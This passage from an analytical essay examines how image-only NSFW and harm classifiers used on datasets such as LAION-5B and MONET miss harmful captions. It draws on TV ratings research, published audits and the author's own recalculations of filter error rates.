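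Sexual behaviour, as the researchers defined it, began with physical flirting and went on through passionate kissing and intimate touching to intercourse. Talk about sex included gossip, propositions, discussion of sexual crimes and expert advice. In the representative sample, 675 programmes (70%) had sexual content of some kind, 651 (68%) had talk about sex and 338 (35%) had sexual behaviour. The number with sexual content but no sexual behaviour is therefore

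$$675-338=337,$$

which is 49.9% of the 675. The same subtraction works for two of the earlier reports, whose totals Kunkel and colleagues print beside their own:

| Season | Programmes sampled | With sexual content | Talk only | Behaviour only | Both | Talk only, as a share of those with sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 942 | 528 | 307 | 24 | 197 | 58% |
| 2001–02 | 937 | 595 | 296 | 24 | 275 | 50% |
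| 2004–05 | 959 | 675 | 337 | 24 | 314 | 50% |

A viewer who watched the 2004–05 programmes without sound would have found no sexual behaviour in half of those with sexual content, even if they had recognised every kiss and suggestive glance that the students recorded. Someone who only listened would have missed at most 24 programmes out of 675. The true number may be lower, because the students did not record seductive talk as talk when it accompanied sexual behaviour.

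The gap is wider for individual scenes. Of the 3,783 scenes with sexual content in the sample, 878 showed behaviour and the other 2,905 (77%) contained only talk. Someone watching without sound could therefore identify a programme as sexual from a single kiss and still miss most of its sexual content.

The researchers' definitions affect these figures in both directions. They ignored behaviour in the background of a scene, such as a couple kissing behind the main characters, so some "talk only" programmes may have shown a little sexual behaviour. But they counted intercourse as behaviour even when a programme only implied it, for instance by showing a couple awake in bed discussing the night before, and someone watching without sound might miss some of that. A filter that looks only for nudity would catch much less than a person watching for flirting and kisses, since only 5% of the programmes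 that showed or implied intercourse included full nudity.

These numbers apply only to sex, not to everything a rating body considers. Television characters talk about sex far more often than they have it, so a picture-only check would miss many sexual references. It would probably do much better with violence, which the BBFC regards as largely visual. It would do worse with swearing, which usually doesn't appear in the picture.

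Much of the talk was also fairly innocent. About 70% of the 3,736 instances were comments on someone's sexual interests, such as a mother asking her daughter whether she minds that her boyfriend is seeing other people. Another 16% concerned sexual crimes. In the television film *Stone Cold*, a police chief offers a lift to a 16-year-old girl, names the three classmates he believes raped her, and promises to help if she will talk. The picture shows two people in a car, but a parent might well want a warning about the conversation, even though the scene is entirely sympathetic to the girl.

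The BBFC gives that sort of warning in its notes on individual films. In its entry for *The Big Gundown*, a western it classified in 2022, the BBFC describes the sexual violence on screen and then mentions "numerous verbal references to the rape and murder of a 12-year-old girl".

### Labels that broadcasters left out

A label for dialogue helps only if somebody applies it. Congress wanted parents to be able to block programmes automatically with the V-chip, a device in the television set that reads a programme's rating. The letters came into use in October 1997. A year later Kunkel and another group of researchers compared them with the content of more than 1,000 hours of television on 11 channels.

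They found that most of the programmes that seemed to need the letters did not have them. The figures below come from Kurosaka's *Study* (1998), the University of California's press release on the work. The last column comes from a survey of parents, the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001).

| Letter | Content | Programmes with this content but without the letter | Average scenes of it in those programmes | Parents who knew the letter's meaning in 2001 |
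|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | Violence | 79% | 5 | 62% |
| S | Sexual behaviour | 92% | 2 | 52% |
| D | Sexual dialogue | 83% | 3.9 | 5% |
| L | Adult language | 91% | 4.8 | 50% |

Among children's programmes with violence, 81% lacked the FV label.

Broadcasters left out D (suggestive dialogue) somewhat less often than S (sexual situations), and L (coarse language) about as often as S, so they evidently did not neglect words in particular. NBC's refusal to use any of the letters explains some of the omissions, but one network out of 11 channels cannot account for rates this high. The researchers also blamed other industry policies and the design of the system. Their percentages depend on their own view of which programmes needed a letter, and a broadcaster might have thought that two scenes of kissing did not need one.

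Four years later, the team published the work in an academic journal. *Deciphering the V-chip* (Kunkel, Farinola and colleagues, 2002) again reported that the letters were missing from the vast majority of programmes with violence, sex or adult language, but found that the age ratings reflected content reasonably well. Parents who blocked everything above a certain age rating would therefore have got some protection, but relying on D to block sexual talk would have given them very little, and the survey suggests that hardly any parents knew enough to use D this way. Yet 55% of parents in the same survey thought that the content labels were the most useful part of the rating, against 18% who preferred the age. Anyone who labels datasets in the same way would face both missing labels and labels that few people understand.

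Other researchers had less confidence in the age ratings. For *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings*, Walsh and Gentile (2001) paid 55 adults, nearly all parents or grandparents, to judge 276 films, 253 television programmes and 166 games. At least five people scored each title for violence, offensive language, nudity, sexual content and other matters. The raters considered only 60% of PG-13 films and 15% of TV-14 programmes clearly suitable for 13- to 17-year-olds.

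These raters were not a random sample, but in a separate survey of 600 households most parents agreed with their scores. When they disagreed with the industry, it was mainly over violence. This is slight evidence against the idea that rating bodies underrate words, because the parents could have objected more to offensive language, which they scored separately, but mostly wanted stricter treatment of things they could see.

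### What verbal content does to viewers

A programme can contain a lot of sexual talk or swearing without harming anyone. The BBFC bases its rules on language mainly on what people find offensive and what parents fear. Its *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* describes the research for the 2024 guidelines, which used surveys, focus groups and screenings, and whose material included 33 complete films and 151 clips. Parents worried that children would hear and repeat words with sexual or misogynistic connotations, and the board responded by warning that terms such as "son of a bitch" might now need a higher rating. It had listed the same phrase as mild bad language in its 2022 entry for *The Big Gundown*. Parents objected to the phrase more two years later, although it had presumably not become more harmful.

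Adults can also hold children to a different standard from their own. In the BBFC's *Use of strong language is on the rise*, which describes the 2021 research, six in ten people said swearing was part of their daily lives, while parents did not want to hear more of it in films and programmes. This is good evidence of what the public wants from a rating, but it does not show that hearing the c-word harms a child. In the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings*, 55% of American parents thought that sex in the media contributed "a lot" to young people's behaviour, and 43% thought the same of violence. They may be right, but a survey of their beliefs cannot show whether they are.

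Some research has examined the effects of sexual talk. In the introduction to the 2005 report, Kunkel and colleagues describe a study by Collins and colleagues (2004) that followed a nationally representative sample of American 12- to 17-year-olds. Those who watched more sexual content on television tended to start having sex earlier. A teenager whose viewing was one standard deviation above average behaved like an average viewer 9 to 17 months older. Programmes with talk about sex carried the same risk as programmes that depicted it.

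Following the teenagers over time did not allow Collins's team to identify television as a cause, although Kunkel and colleagues thought it did. Knowing that the viewing came first helps, but a teenager who is already curious about sex may choose such programmes and also start having sex earlier, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Separating the effects of talk and behaviour is even harder. In the 2004–05 sample, 314 of the 338 programmes with sexual behaviour also had talk about sex, so most teenagers who saw a lot of sexual behaviour must also have heard a lot of talk about sex. That overlap alone could make the two appear equally risky.

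An experiment avoids much of this difficulty, because the researcher decides who watches what. Taylor (2005), also summarised in the report, showed college students scenes from series such as *Friends* and *Ally McBeal* that presented casual sex as acceptable, either in conversation or in action. Both versions made students more permissive about casual sex and changed their impression of what other people do, but only if they found the programme realistic. The change in attitudes may not last or affect behaviour, and college students are older than the children whom ratings mainly protect. Still, the experiment is better evidence than the survey of teenagers that talk alone can have an effect.

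Both studies are about sex, so they don't show how slurs, threats or insults affect the people who hear them. Such language is closer to the captions that worried Birhane and colleagues.

Sexual talk can also do some good. Collins and other colleagues surveyed a national sample of 12- to 17-year-olds who had seen an episode of *Friends* about a condom that failed. As many as 17% had learned something about condoms, and 10% had talked to an adult about how well condoms work. A check that removed all talk about sex would have removed that episode.

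## How an image-only NSFW filter works

A photograph of a woman beside a swimming pool might have alt-text that describes the scene and then insults her in obscene terms. If the text matches the picture well enough to pass LAION's CLIP test, the pair is included in LAION-5B, but LAION's NSFW classifier receives only the photograph.

### From a photograph to a tag

Software shrinks the image to 224 pixels square and passes it through the image half of CLIP. LAION used a version called ViT-L/14, which is larger than the one in its matching test and turns any image into a list of 768 numbers. A much smaller neural network then reduces the list to a single number. LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022), the classifier's web page, gives the range as 0 to 1, with 1 meaning NSFW. The small network takes only the image's list as input, although CLIP's text half could have turned the alt-text into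 a list as well.

LAION published the result as "punsafe", the estimated probability that an image is unsafe. In its own statistics, LAION counted anything above 0.5 as unsafe, which came to 2.9% of LAION-2B-en, and it told users that they could choose another threshold. It did not use the score to delete anything, since Schuhmann and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to study offensive material. If the photograph by the pool scores 0.3, a user who filters at 0.5 keeps both the image and its caption. If it scores 0.6, that user loses both, while a user who ignores the tag trains on both.

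The smaller LAION-400M offered only three labels: "unlikely", "unsure" and "NSFW". Its users could keep or drop the whole "unsure" group but could not rank the images within it. A continuous score lets users choose their own threshold. LAION later used 0.45 for one purpose and 0.95 for another, while a group of outside auditors used 0.7.

The classifier learned what counts as "unsafe" from its training images, which LAION collected mostly by machine. Schuhmann and colleagues chose keywords for five categories (neutral, drawing, porn, hentai and "sexy") and retrieved images from LAION-400M whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of the keywords. Together with some images from two art collections, this produced about 682,000 images, though it is unclear from the paper how many were used to train the final classifier. Porn, hentai and "sexy" counted as unsafe. All three are sexual, so these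 categories would not teach the classifier to flag a beating or a swastika.

The paper's main text warns users against relying on the tags to make a truly safe dataset, but an appendix says the tags give confidence that a generative model trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images. The classifier is also used outside LAION. NVIDIA's documentation lists it as the NSFW model in NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data.

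### What an accuracy of 96.1% means

LAION tested the classifier on 3,000 images labelled by people, half of them safe and half unsafe, and it got 96.1% right. High accuracy means less in a real dataset, where unsafe images are much rarer than in this test. If 2.9% of LAION-2B-en were unsafe, a program that called every image safe would be right 97.1% of the time without catching any unsafe ones.

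The figure also hides how the mistakes divide between unsafe images that the classifier missed and safe ones that it flagged. In a test with equal halves, the miss rate $m$ and the false-alarm rate $a$ must add up to twice the overall error:

$$m+a=2\times(1-0.961)=0.078$$

The share of LAION-2B-en that the classifier flagged gives a second equation. If $p$ is the true share of unsafe images, and if the error rates in the dataset are the same as in the test, then

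$$p(1-m)+(1-p)a=0.029$$

Nobody knows $p$, but each guess at it fixes the other two numbers. For every million images, the results are roughly these:

| True share of unsafe images | Unsafe images caught | Unsafe images missed | Safe images flagged | Share of flagged images that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,400 | 600 | 19,600 | 32% |
| 2% | 18,700 | 1,300 | 10,300 | 64% |
| 3% | 27,700 | 2,300 | 1,300 | 96% |

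All three rows are consistent with LAION's published figures. In the first row, two out of three flagged images are safe, while in the last almost none are. Across 2.3 billion pairs, the filter would miss between 1.3 million and 5.3 million unsafe images. The real error rates may well differ from those in the test, which widens the range further.

### Whose pictures the classifiers flag by mistake

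NSFW classifiers wrongly flag photographs of some people more often than photographs of others. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran LAION's classifier and two others on photographs of people from two standard collections, Conceptual Captions and COCO. They treated all of these photographs as safe, so every flag counted as a mistake. For comparison, they added 11,685 pictures without people.

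At a threshold of 0.7, LAION's classifier flagged one of the pictures without people. In Conceptual Captions it flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.7% of the images of men. In COCO, which mostly shows everyday scenes, the figures were 5.1% and 0.8%. Many of the women were eating, playing sport or posing for the camera. The auditors covered parts of each image to find which areas raised the score. The face raised it most, and in one picture a woman's face raised it more than the man next to her, who was showing much more skin.

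Stable Diffusion's safety checker had a smaller gap, flagging 5.5% of the images of women and 4.1% of the images of men in Conceptual Captions. It works differently, by measuring how close an image is to 17 concepts that its makers have not disclosed. It also wrongly flagged images of sausages and doughnuts.

Some of the 18.5% may not be mistakes by LAION's own standard, which counted "sexy" pictures as unsafe. The classifier may have learned to flag glamour photographs that the auditors considered safe. Conceptual Captions comes from the open web and probably contains more of these photographs than COCO does. But the COCO gap is more than sixfold, and glamour photographs can hardly explain all of it. LAION's classifier also flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people in Conceptual Captions and 1.9% of darker-skinned people, although the darker-skinned group was only about an eighth the size of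 the lighter-skinned group.

Leu and colleagues did not measure how many unsafe images the classifiers missed, because they had no reliable set of labelled unsafe images and had ethical objections to downloading one. The audit is therefore good evidence only about what these classifiers wrongly remove.

### Q16, the classifier for other kinds of harm

LAION ran a second image classifier, called Q16, to find disturbing material that is not necessarily sexual. It is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety.

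Q16 also relies on CLIP, but it uses tuned prompts instead of a new network trained on top. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) describes tuning these prompts, which are the input to CLIP's text half, with photographs that people had rated for how moral or immoral their content seemed. CLIP then compares a new image with the tuned prompts. Q16's developers used only photographs rated below 1.5, rather than 2.5, as negative examples, which made the classifier more conservative.

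An earlier paper by the makers of Q16, *Inferring Offensiveness In Images From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), tried the method on standard image collections. The method mostly flagged objects and animals with unpleasant associations, along with a few scenes such as a bathtub stained with blood. Software that has to recognise everyday objects may need such pictures, so the paper suggests that a person make the final selection.

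On the English part of LAION-5B, Q16 flagged images associated with weapons, murder, slavery, racism and hate, as well as a lot of pornography. It may also have flagged Halloween costumes, comics and games. Schuhmann and colleagues identified these themes by counting words in the alt-text of the flagged images. They used the captions only to describe images Q16 had already selected, so the count did not include hateful captions beside inoffensive pictures.

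Q16 covers more kinds of harm than the NSFW classifier, and Schuhmann and colleagues list text among what it can detect in an image. A slur painted on a wall might therefore raise a photograph's score, but the same slur in the caption can't affect it.

### Why the matching test does not fill the gap

LAION did run every caption through the CLIP matching test, but an offensive caption can pass it, as the example of Eileen Collins's portrait showed. The test may still remove some bad captions by accident, because spam and obscene search terms often have little to do with the image. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of this. It audited the same kind of filter on the small version of CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind DataComp. That version has 12.8 million pairs, and the audit kept the 30% with the highest matching scores, as DataComp's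 makers had done.

The researchers looked up the type of website the image came from for about 400,000 of the pairs. Roughly 4,100 came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as NSFW. The researchers checked the text of these pairs by hand and found 211 sexually explicit captions, all of which had passed DataComp's own text filter. Only 11 of the 211, or 5%, then passed the matching test, compared with 30% of pairs in general.

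The matching test removed most of the explicit captions, even though nobody designed it to. But Hong and colleagues estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 would still pass in the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs. Their estimate rests on eleven cases, which is too few for such a narrow range. A conventional 95% interval would run from about 180,000 to 630,000. The true total could be even higher, because they examined only English text from sites already classed as NSFW. They also counted only sexual captions, and hateful captions may match their pictures better.

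The audit mainly concerned which people the matching test excludes. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, well above the average. Websites from Western countries had higher pass rates than others, and stock-photo sites had the highest.

Hong and colleagues also used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate the sex and age of people in about 11,000 images that contained a single face. There were 42% more images of men than of women before the matching test and 64% more afterwards. The test was especially likely to remove images of older women and younger men. The software is sometimes wrong, and the audit does not prove that CLIP treats a picture differently because it shows a woman. Pictures of men might come more often from websites with careful alt-text. Whatever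 the cause, a developer who applies the matching test and then LAION's NSFW tag is using two filters that tend to remove images of women.

### Re-LAION-5B and lists of known images

Neither classifier was reliable enough to keep out illegal material. LAION had again used CLIP to try to remove it before the first release, but David Thiel's Stanford investigation found 1,008 working links to known or likely child sexual abuse images, which led to the dataset's withdrawal. LAION (2024) explained that it had used hash matching instead for the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

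A hash is a short code computed from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and for practical purposes different files have different ones. An organisation legally allowed to examine abuse images can therefore share a list of their hashes without sharing the images. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection together supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied another 3,114.

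LAION already had hashes for its own images. It had computed them in March 2023 for another reason, to detect whether someone had replaced the picture at a web address with a different one. It could therefore compare the lists without opening a single suspect link. It found 2,236 matching links and removed them, about one in 2.6 million. (The matches that it reports for the separate lists add up to 2,861, presumably because some images were on more than one list.)

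LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands of such links. Many of the links are probably dead, so 2,236 is an upper bound on working links to files that the two organisations and Thiel already knew about. It can't be an upper bound on all abuse images in the dataset, because the lists don't include images that nobody has reported.

Hash matching of this kind also misses altered copies, because saving a known image again at slightly lower quality changes the file and therefore its hash. A perceptual hash can catch such copies. *MONET* describes one used to find duplicates, which converts an image to grey, shrinks it to 32 pixels square and records its broad pattern of light and dark in 64 bits. Two copies that differ only in compression get the same or nearly the same code. But flipping, cropping or recolouring an image can change its code a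 great deal, and unrelated images can have almost the same code. In one group of false matches, a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug got nearly identical codes because each was a small object on a plain background.

Both kinds of hash depend only on the picture, so an innocent photograph has the same hash whatever its caption. No list of known images will contain such a photograph.

LAION removed more than the material on the lists when it prepared the two versions of Re-LAION-5B. For the "research" version, it removed a pair if the image scored above 0.95 on the NSFW classifier and the caption contained suspicious keywords, taken from the recommendations of child-protection organisations. This removed about 65 million pairs, or 1.1% of the original dataset. For the "research-safe" version, it also removed every image that scored above 0.45, which brought the total removed to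 176 million, or 3%.

The keyword check removed a pair only if its caption matched a keyword and its image scored above 0.95, so a pair with an alarming caption and a low image score stayed in. The keywords made no difference in the "research-safe" version, which already removed every image scoring above 0.45. LAION says it chose 0.95 because no confirmed match scored lower. But it also reports on the same page that Thiel sent hashes for 92 images that did score lower, so the threshold was probably too high to catch all the material of this kind that the lists had missed.

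### MONET's three detectors

*MONET*, a 2026 dataset that draws on Re-LAION, shows how much more careful image screening has become. The company Jasper started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs from several sources and reduced them to 103.8 million. It checked for unsafe images with two public detectors, Falcon and Bumble, and one of its own, and used a union rule, removing an image if any of the three flagged it.

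A union rule catches more because different detectors make different mistakes. If each of three detectors missed 10% of unsafe images, and their misses were unrelated, only one unsafe image in 1,000 would get past all three. In practice, some images are probably hard for more than one detector, so the real benefit is smaller. The detectors' false alarms also add up. Many of the images that Falcon rejected were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe, and those just above Bumble's threshold were often nude sculptures and paintings. The makers accepted these false alarms to miss fewer unsafe images.

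To check the result, they looked at the 100 remaining images most similar to a few known NSFW images and found nothing harmful. This is reassuring about images like those, but it would not reveal kinds of unsafe images they hadn't thought to look for.

All three detectors examine only the image. MONET's appendix on filtering covers web addresses, watermarks and NSFW images, and its datasheet lists the other processing steps. Neither mentions screening the original captions, which accompany 81.7% of the entries. The text in some of the source datasets may have been screened before it was added to MONET.

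MONET includes new captions that developers can use instead of the original alt-text. Four vision-language models wrote them, mostly in response to a simple request to describe the image, so insults in the original text could not carry over directly. The dataset also contains 13.8 million generated images, and a language model was instructed to remove unsafe content from the prompts used to make them. But the release still includes the original captions, and developers who train on those have to do any further screening themselves.

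## How much harmful text remains beside images that pass

A developer who trains on MONET's original captions or on LAION's captions has to decide whether the text needs screening, which depends partly on how much of it is harmful. The main public evidence comes from two audits of LAION data that Birhane published with different groups of colleagues in 2021 and 2023.

### Sexual keywords and the image tag

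In September 2021, Birhane and colleagues typed ordinary words such as "aunty" and "Latina" into the search page for LAION-400M and got pornography. LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was NSFW, so the search software, which used CLIP to pick the images, might have been at fault. To rule this out, they downloaded the dataset's captions and web addresses and searched those directly.

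They looked for captions containing "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "nun" or "Latina". They then checked whether the caption or the image's address also contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult". Finally, they looked up the tag that LAION had given each of these pairs on the basis of its image:

| Word in the caption | Captions found | With one of the seven terms | Tagged "unlikely" | Tagged "unsure" | Tagged "NSFW" |
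|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 9,327 (79%) | 2,291 (19%) | 164 (1%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 1,623 (59%) | 863 (31%) | 273 (10%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 4,013 (38%) | 5,724 (54%) | 918 (9%) |

Altogether, 25,201 pairs contained one of the seven terms. Removing only the pairs tagged "NSFW" would have left about 95% of them, and removing the "unsure" pairs as well would have left 59%. LAION had described the tag as conservative, meaning that it would err on the side of flagging harmless images rather than missing bad ones. (For two of the terms, the tag counts add up to slightly less than the total.)

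The keyword check was crude, so some of the 25,201 pairs were probably harmless. "Adult" would match a nun costume in adult sizes, and if the software also matched letters inside longer words, "hot" would match any web address containing "photo". Other pairs may have had explicit pictures as well as explicit words, in which case the image classifier missed them. The researchers had also picked words they expected to turn up pornography. Their results are good evidence that the tag was unreliable, but they don't show how common harmful captions are in the dataset as a whole, or how many accompany harmless pictures.

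### The Hate Content Rate

The 2023 audit used random samples instead. LAION-400M comes as 32 files and LAION-2B-en as 128, and Birhane and colleagues took 100,000 captions from each file. This gave them 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran all of these through pysentimiento, a free text classifier that gives a caption separate scores for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. (The scores for the "don like nancy" T-shirt came from pysentimiento.)

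They then calculated what they call the Hate Content Rate, the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold. For a kind of speech $k$ and a threshold $t$, it is

$$\text{HCR}_k(t)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(p_{k,i}>t)$$

where $N$ is the number of captions in the sample and $p_{k,i}$ is the score of caption $i$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum is just a count. A second version of the rate, "any of the three", counts a caption if its highest score of the three exceeds the threshold.

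At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, or roughly 9,500 and 44,000 captions in the samples. The audit gives these same figures for hateful speech alone and for any of the three categories. The two rates can't be exactly equal, since the T-shirt slogan counts only towards the broader rate, but they are presumably close.

With samples this large, chance can explain very little of the difference between the datasets. The 95% intervals run from 0.292% to 0.304% for the smaller dataset and from 0.341% to 0.347% for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues report an increase of 12% by comparing the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second. The central estimates differ by 15%. A few bad files did not cause the increase, because the rates for individual files cluster closely around the average in both datasets. One possible cause is that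 LAION relaxed its CLIP matching threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Another is that it drew more heavily on the worse parts of Common Crawl to find more pairs.

Both rates are low compared with an earlier estimate for Common Crawl itself. Luccioni and Viviano, cited in the 2021 audit by Birhane and colleagues, put hate speech there at between 4% and 5%. They used different detectors, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Captions also leave much less room for abuse than whole web pages. In LAION-2B-en they average 67 characters, according to Romain Beaumont's 2022 announcement of LAION-5B on LAION's website.

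### How many hateful captions the image filter leaves

The audit next compared the captions in the LAION-2B-en sample with the scores that LAION's NSFW classifier had given their images. The table shows how the scores for hateful speech were distributed on each side of the image threshold of 0.5:

| Caption's score for hateful speech | Beside images that pass | Beside flagged images |
|---|---|---|
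| 0.25 or less | 99.57% | 91.44% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.24% | 2.31% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.12% | 2.40% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.12% | 3.85% |
| **All above 0.5** | **0.24%** | **6.25%** |

Captions beside flagged images were 26 times as likely to count as hateful as captions beside images that passed. Even so, the image score only weakly predicts the caption's score for hateful speech. The correlation between the two was 0.227, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of that figure is about 0.05, so the image score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the hate score. The correlation was 0.215 for targeted speech and 0.076 for aggressive speech.

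Birhane and colleagues did not report how many of the sampled images the classifier had flagged, or what share of the hateful captions would remain after filtering. Their figures allow an estimate of both. If $f$ is the share of images flagged, then the rates in the two groups must average out to the overall rate:

$$6.25f+0.24(1-f)=0.344$$

This gives $f=0.0173$, or about 1.7% of images. In a million pairs, the filter would flag 17,300 images, of which about 1,080 have hateful captions. It would pass the other 982,700, of which about 2,360 have hateful captions. The filter would therefore leave 2,360 of the 3,440 hateful captions in the data, or 69%.

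Beaumont reports a different value for $f$ in LAION's own statistics, where the classifier flagged 2.9% of the images. At that rate, a million pairs would include about 1,810 hateful captions beside flagged images and 2,330 beside images that pass, so 56% of the hateful captions would remain. But the overall rate of hateful captions would then be 0.414% instead of 0.344%, a difference too large to be explained by rounding. It is unclear which of the published numbers is wrong. The safest reading is that between 56% and 69% of the captions that pysentimiento called hateful were beside images that passed.

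Birhane and colleagues accurately describe what remains as "trace amounts". About one in 420 of the images that pass has a hateful caption, so someone browsing the filtered dataset would seldom see one. But 33 to 57 images pass for every one flagged, so the filter leaves most of the hateful captions in the dataset, even though the rate is much higher among flagged images.

At a rate of 0.24%, the full dataset of 2.32 billion pairs would contain about 5.4 million hateful captions beside images that pass. Before filtering, the rate of 0.344% gives a total of about 8 million. Birhane and colleagues put this total at 7.9 to 8.6 million, but their own interval supports an upper limit of only 8.05 million, so 8.6 may be a misprint for 8.06. Many of the hateful captions are probably repeats, since an earlier study they cite found that nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en were duplicates.

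LAION's clean-up in 2024 probably changed this number very little. The threshold of 0.45 for its "research-safe" version removes the same captions as a filter set at 0.5, plus only those beside images that scored between 0.45 and 0.5. The audit covered only English captions. The other 3.5 billion or so pairs in LAION-5B have captions in other languages or in no identifiable language, and pysentimiento could have analysed only some of them.

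### Stricter thresholds and other kinds of speech

The share that remains depends on which captions count. The same calculation gives these results for a stricter threshold and for targeted speech:

| Captions counted | Rate beside images that pass | Rate beside flagged images | Share remaining if 1.7% of images are flagged | Share remaining if 2.9% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, above 0.5 | 0.24% | 6.25% | 69% | 56% |
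| Hateful, above 0.75 | 0.12% | 3.85% | 64% | 51% |
| Targeted, above 0.5 | 0.03% | 2.71% | 39% | 27% |

The image filter does slightly better with the captions that pysentimiento was most confident about, and it removes most of the targeted speech. The claim that most harmful text gets past an image filter therefore holds for hateful speech but not for targeted speech. The published figures are too coarse to test the claim for aggressive speech. The audit reports a rate of 0.00% beside images that pass, but if that figure was rounded down, the true rate could be nearly 0.01%. There would then be more aggressive captions beside images that pass than beside flagged images.

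Some of the remaining hateful captions may belong to explicit images that the classifier missed. Those cases would reflect errors in image filtering as well as the lack of a text check, but they can account for only a small part of the total. LAION's test results suggest that its classifier missed at most about 5.3 million unsafe images in LAION-2B-en. If 6.25% of those had hateful captions, as the flagged images do, they would account for about 330,000 of the 5.4 million. Even if the classifier is several times worse on real data than in the test, most of the hateful captions would still be beside images that are not sexually explicit.

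### Mistakes by the text classifier

All of these numbers depend on pysentimiento, and nobody has checked how well it works on alt-text. According to its web page, *Hate Speech detection in English*, its developers took a language model trained on English tweets and trained it further on tweets from a 2019 research competition about hate speech against immigrants and women. Alt-text consists largely of product names, headlines and strings of search terms, and is seldom written like a tweet.

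One caption in LAION-400M is a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to "illegal immigrants" while higher taxes destroyed American jobs. It scored 0.902 for hateful speech. Many readers would not call it hate speech, though it is partisan and unfriendly to immigrants, and plenty of newspapers have printed similar headlines. A classifier trained on hateful tweets about immigrants may score a text too high because it contains the word "immigrants."

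Because hateful captions are so rare, wrongly flagging even a few harmless ones can distort the results. Suppose that pysentimiento wrongly flags one harmless caption in 1,000, which would be excellent. Those mistakes would account for 0.1 percentage points, or about two-fifths, of the 0.24% rate beside images that pass, but would hardly affect the 6.25% rate beside flagged images. Subtracting them from both rates lowers the share of hateful captions that remains after filtering from 69% to 56%, or from 56% to 43% if the image filter flags 2.9% of images. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged about one harmless caption in 420, mistakes would account for the entire rate beside images that pass.

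Some harmful text must remain beside images that pass, because Birhane and colleagues read part of the sample and found captions about sexual violence against women next to inoffensive pictures. They did not publish a count. If people had read even 500 of the flagged captions beside passing images and recorded how many were actually hateful, that count would have given a better estimate of how much remains than the other 12.8 million scores do.

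The classifier must also miss some hateful captions, which would make the true number higher. Its training focused on abuse of two groups, so it may overlook abuse of others or abuse in coded language. If it misses the same proportion beside images that pass the filter as beside images that fail, the share of hateful captions that remains after filtering stays the same and only the count goes up.

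The classifier pysentimiento may also make more mistakes with some writers than with others. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, which found that classifiers trained on several hate-speech datasets were much more likely to label tweets in African-American English as abusive. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on whether pysentimiento has this problem, and they recommended repeating their audit with other classifiers.

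The sources define targeted speech differently, which makes its figures harder to interpret. The pysentimiento web page describes it as speech aimed at a specific individual, while the audit's description also includes groups such as women or immigrants.

A table in the audit's appendix also contradicts the main results. It gives 0.501 as the lowest hate score of any caption beside a flagged image, but the main table puts 91% of those captions at 0.25 or less. It also gives 0.499 as the highest score for targeted speech beside images that pass, but the main table puts 0.03% of those captions above 0.5. The main table is much more plausible. If LAION's classifier flagged 2.9% of images and every flagged image had a hateful caption, the overall Hate Content Rate would be at least 2.9%, more than eight times the reported figure. Part of the appendix table may describe only captions that the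 researchers had already counted as hateful, which others could check using the published scores.

### Sexual pictures and hateful words

LAION's image classifier screens for sexual content, while pysentimiento screens for misogyny and racism. Even a perfect detector of sexual content, run on both the pictures and the captions, would have passed a racist caption beside a photograph of a beach. Some of the 5.4 million captions would therefore have remained even if LAION's filter had covered text, because it targeted a different kind of harm. The television researchers avoided this problem by counting sexual content in both channels, as talk and as behaviour.

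The two categories do overlap. The earlier version of the 2023 audit by Birhane and colleagues prints five captions with their scores. Two of them describe pornographic scenes and have hate scores of 0.934 and 0.983. Such captions usually accompany pictures that an NSFW filter is meant to catch, which probably explains much of the 6.25%. Racist captions have no such link to nudity, so they probably make up a larger share of what the filter leaves behind. This is a guess, because the audit did not sort the captions by subject. It also did not compare them with the results of Q16, LAION's classifier for other disturbing images, which would have been a fairer match for hate speech.

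CommonPool, the collection behind *DataComp*, still contains sexually explicit captions, although its makers screened both images and text. Hong and colleagues found 211 in their sample, or 0.05%, and estimate that the full collection has between 6.3 and 7.2 million. (An ordinary 95% interval for a count of 211 would be a little wider, at about 5.8 to 7.7 million.) Because they read the captions themselves, false alarms are much less of a problem than in the LAION audit.

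These captions are about sex, which the image filter was meant to detect, so they didn't remain because they belonged to a different category. But the researchers did not check whether the pictures were harmless, so some of the 211 may have had explicit pictures that the filter missed. The researchers deliberately did not open the images for five captions that contained words such as "teen" and "schoolgirl".

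### The LLaVA training set

A smaller study, *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues, 2025), screened the 558,000 image-text pairs used in the first stage of training LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The study used an image detector that covers many kinds of harm.

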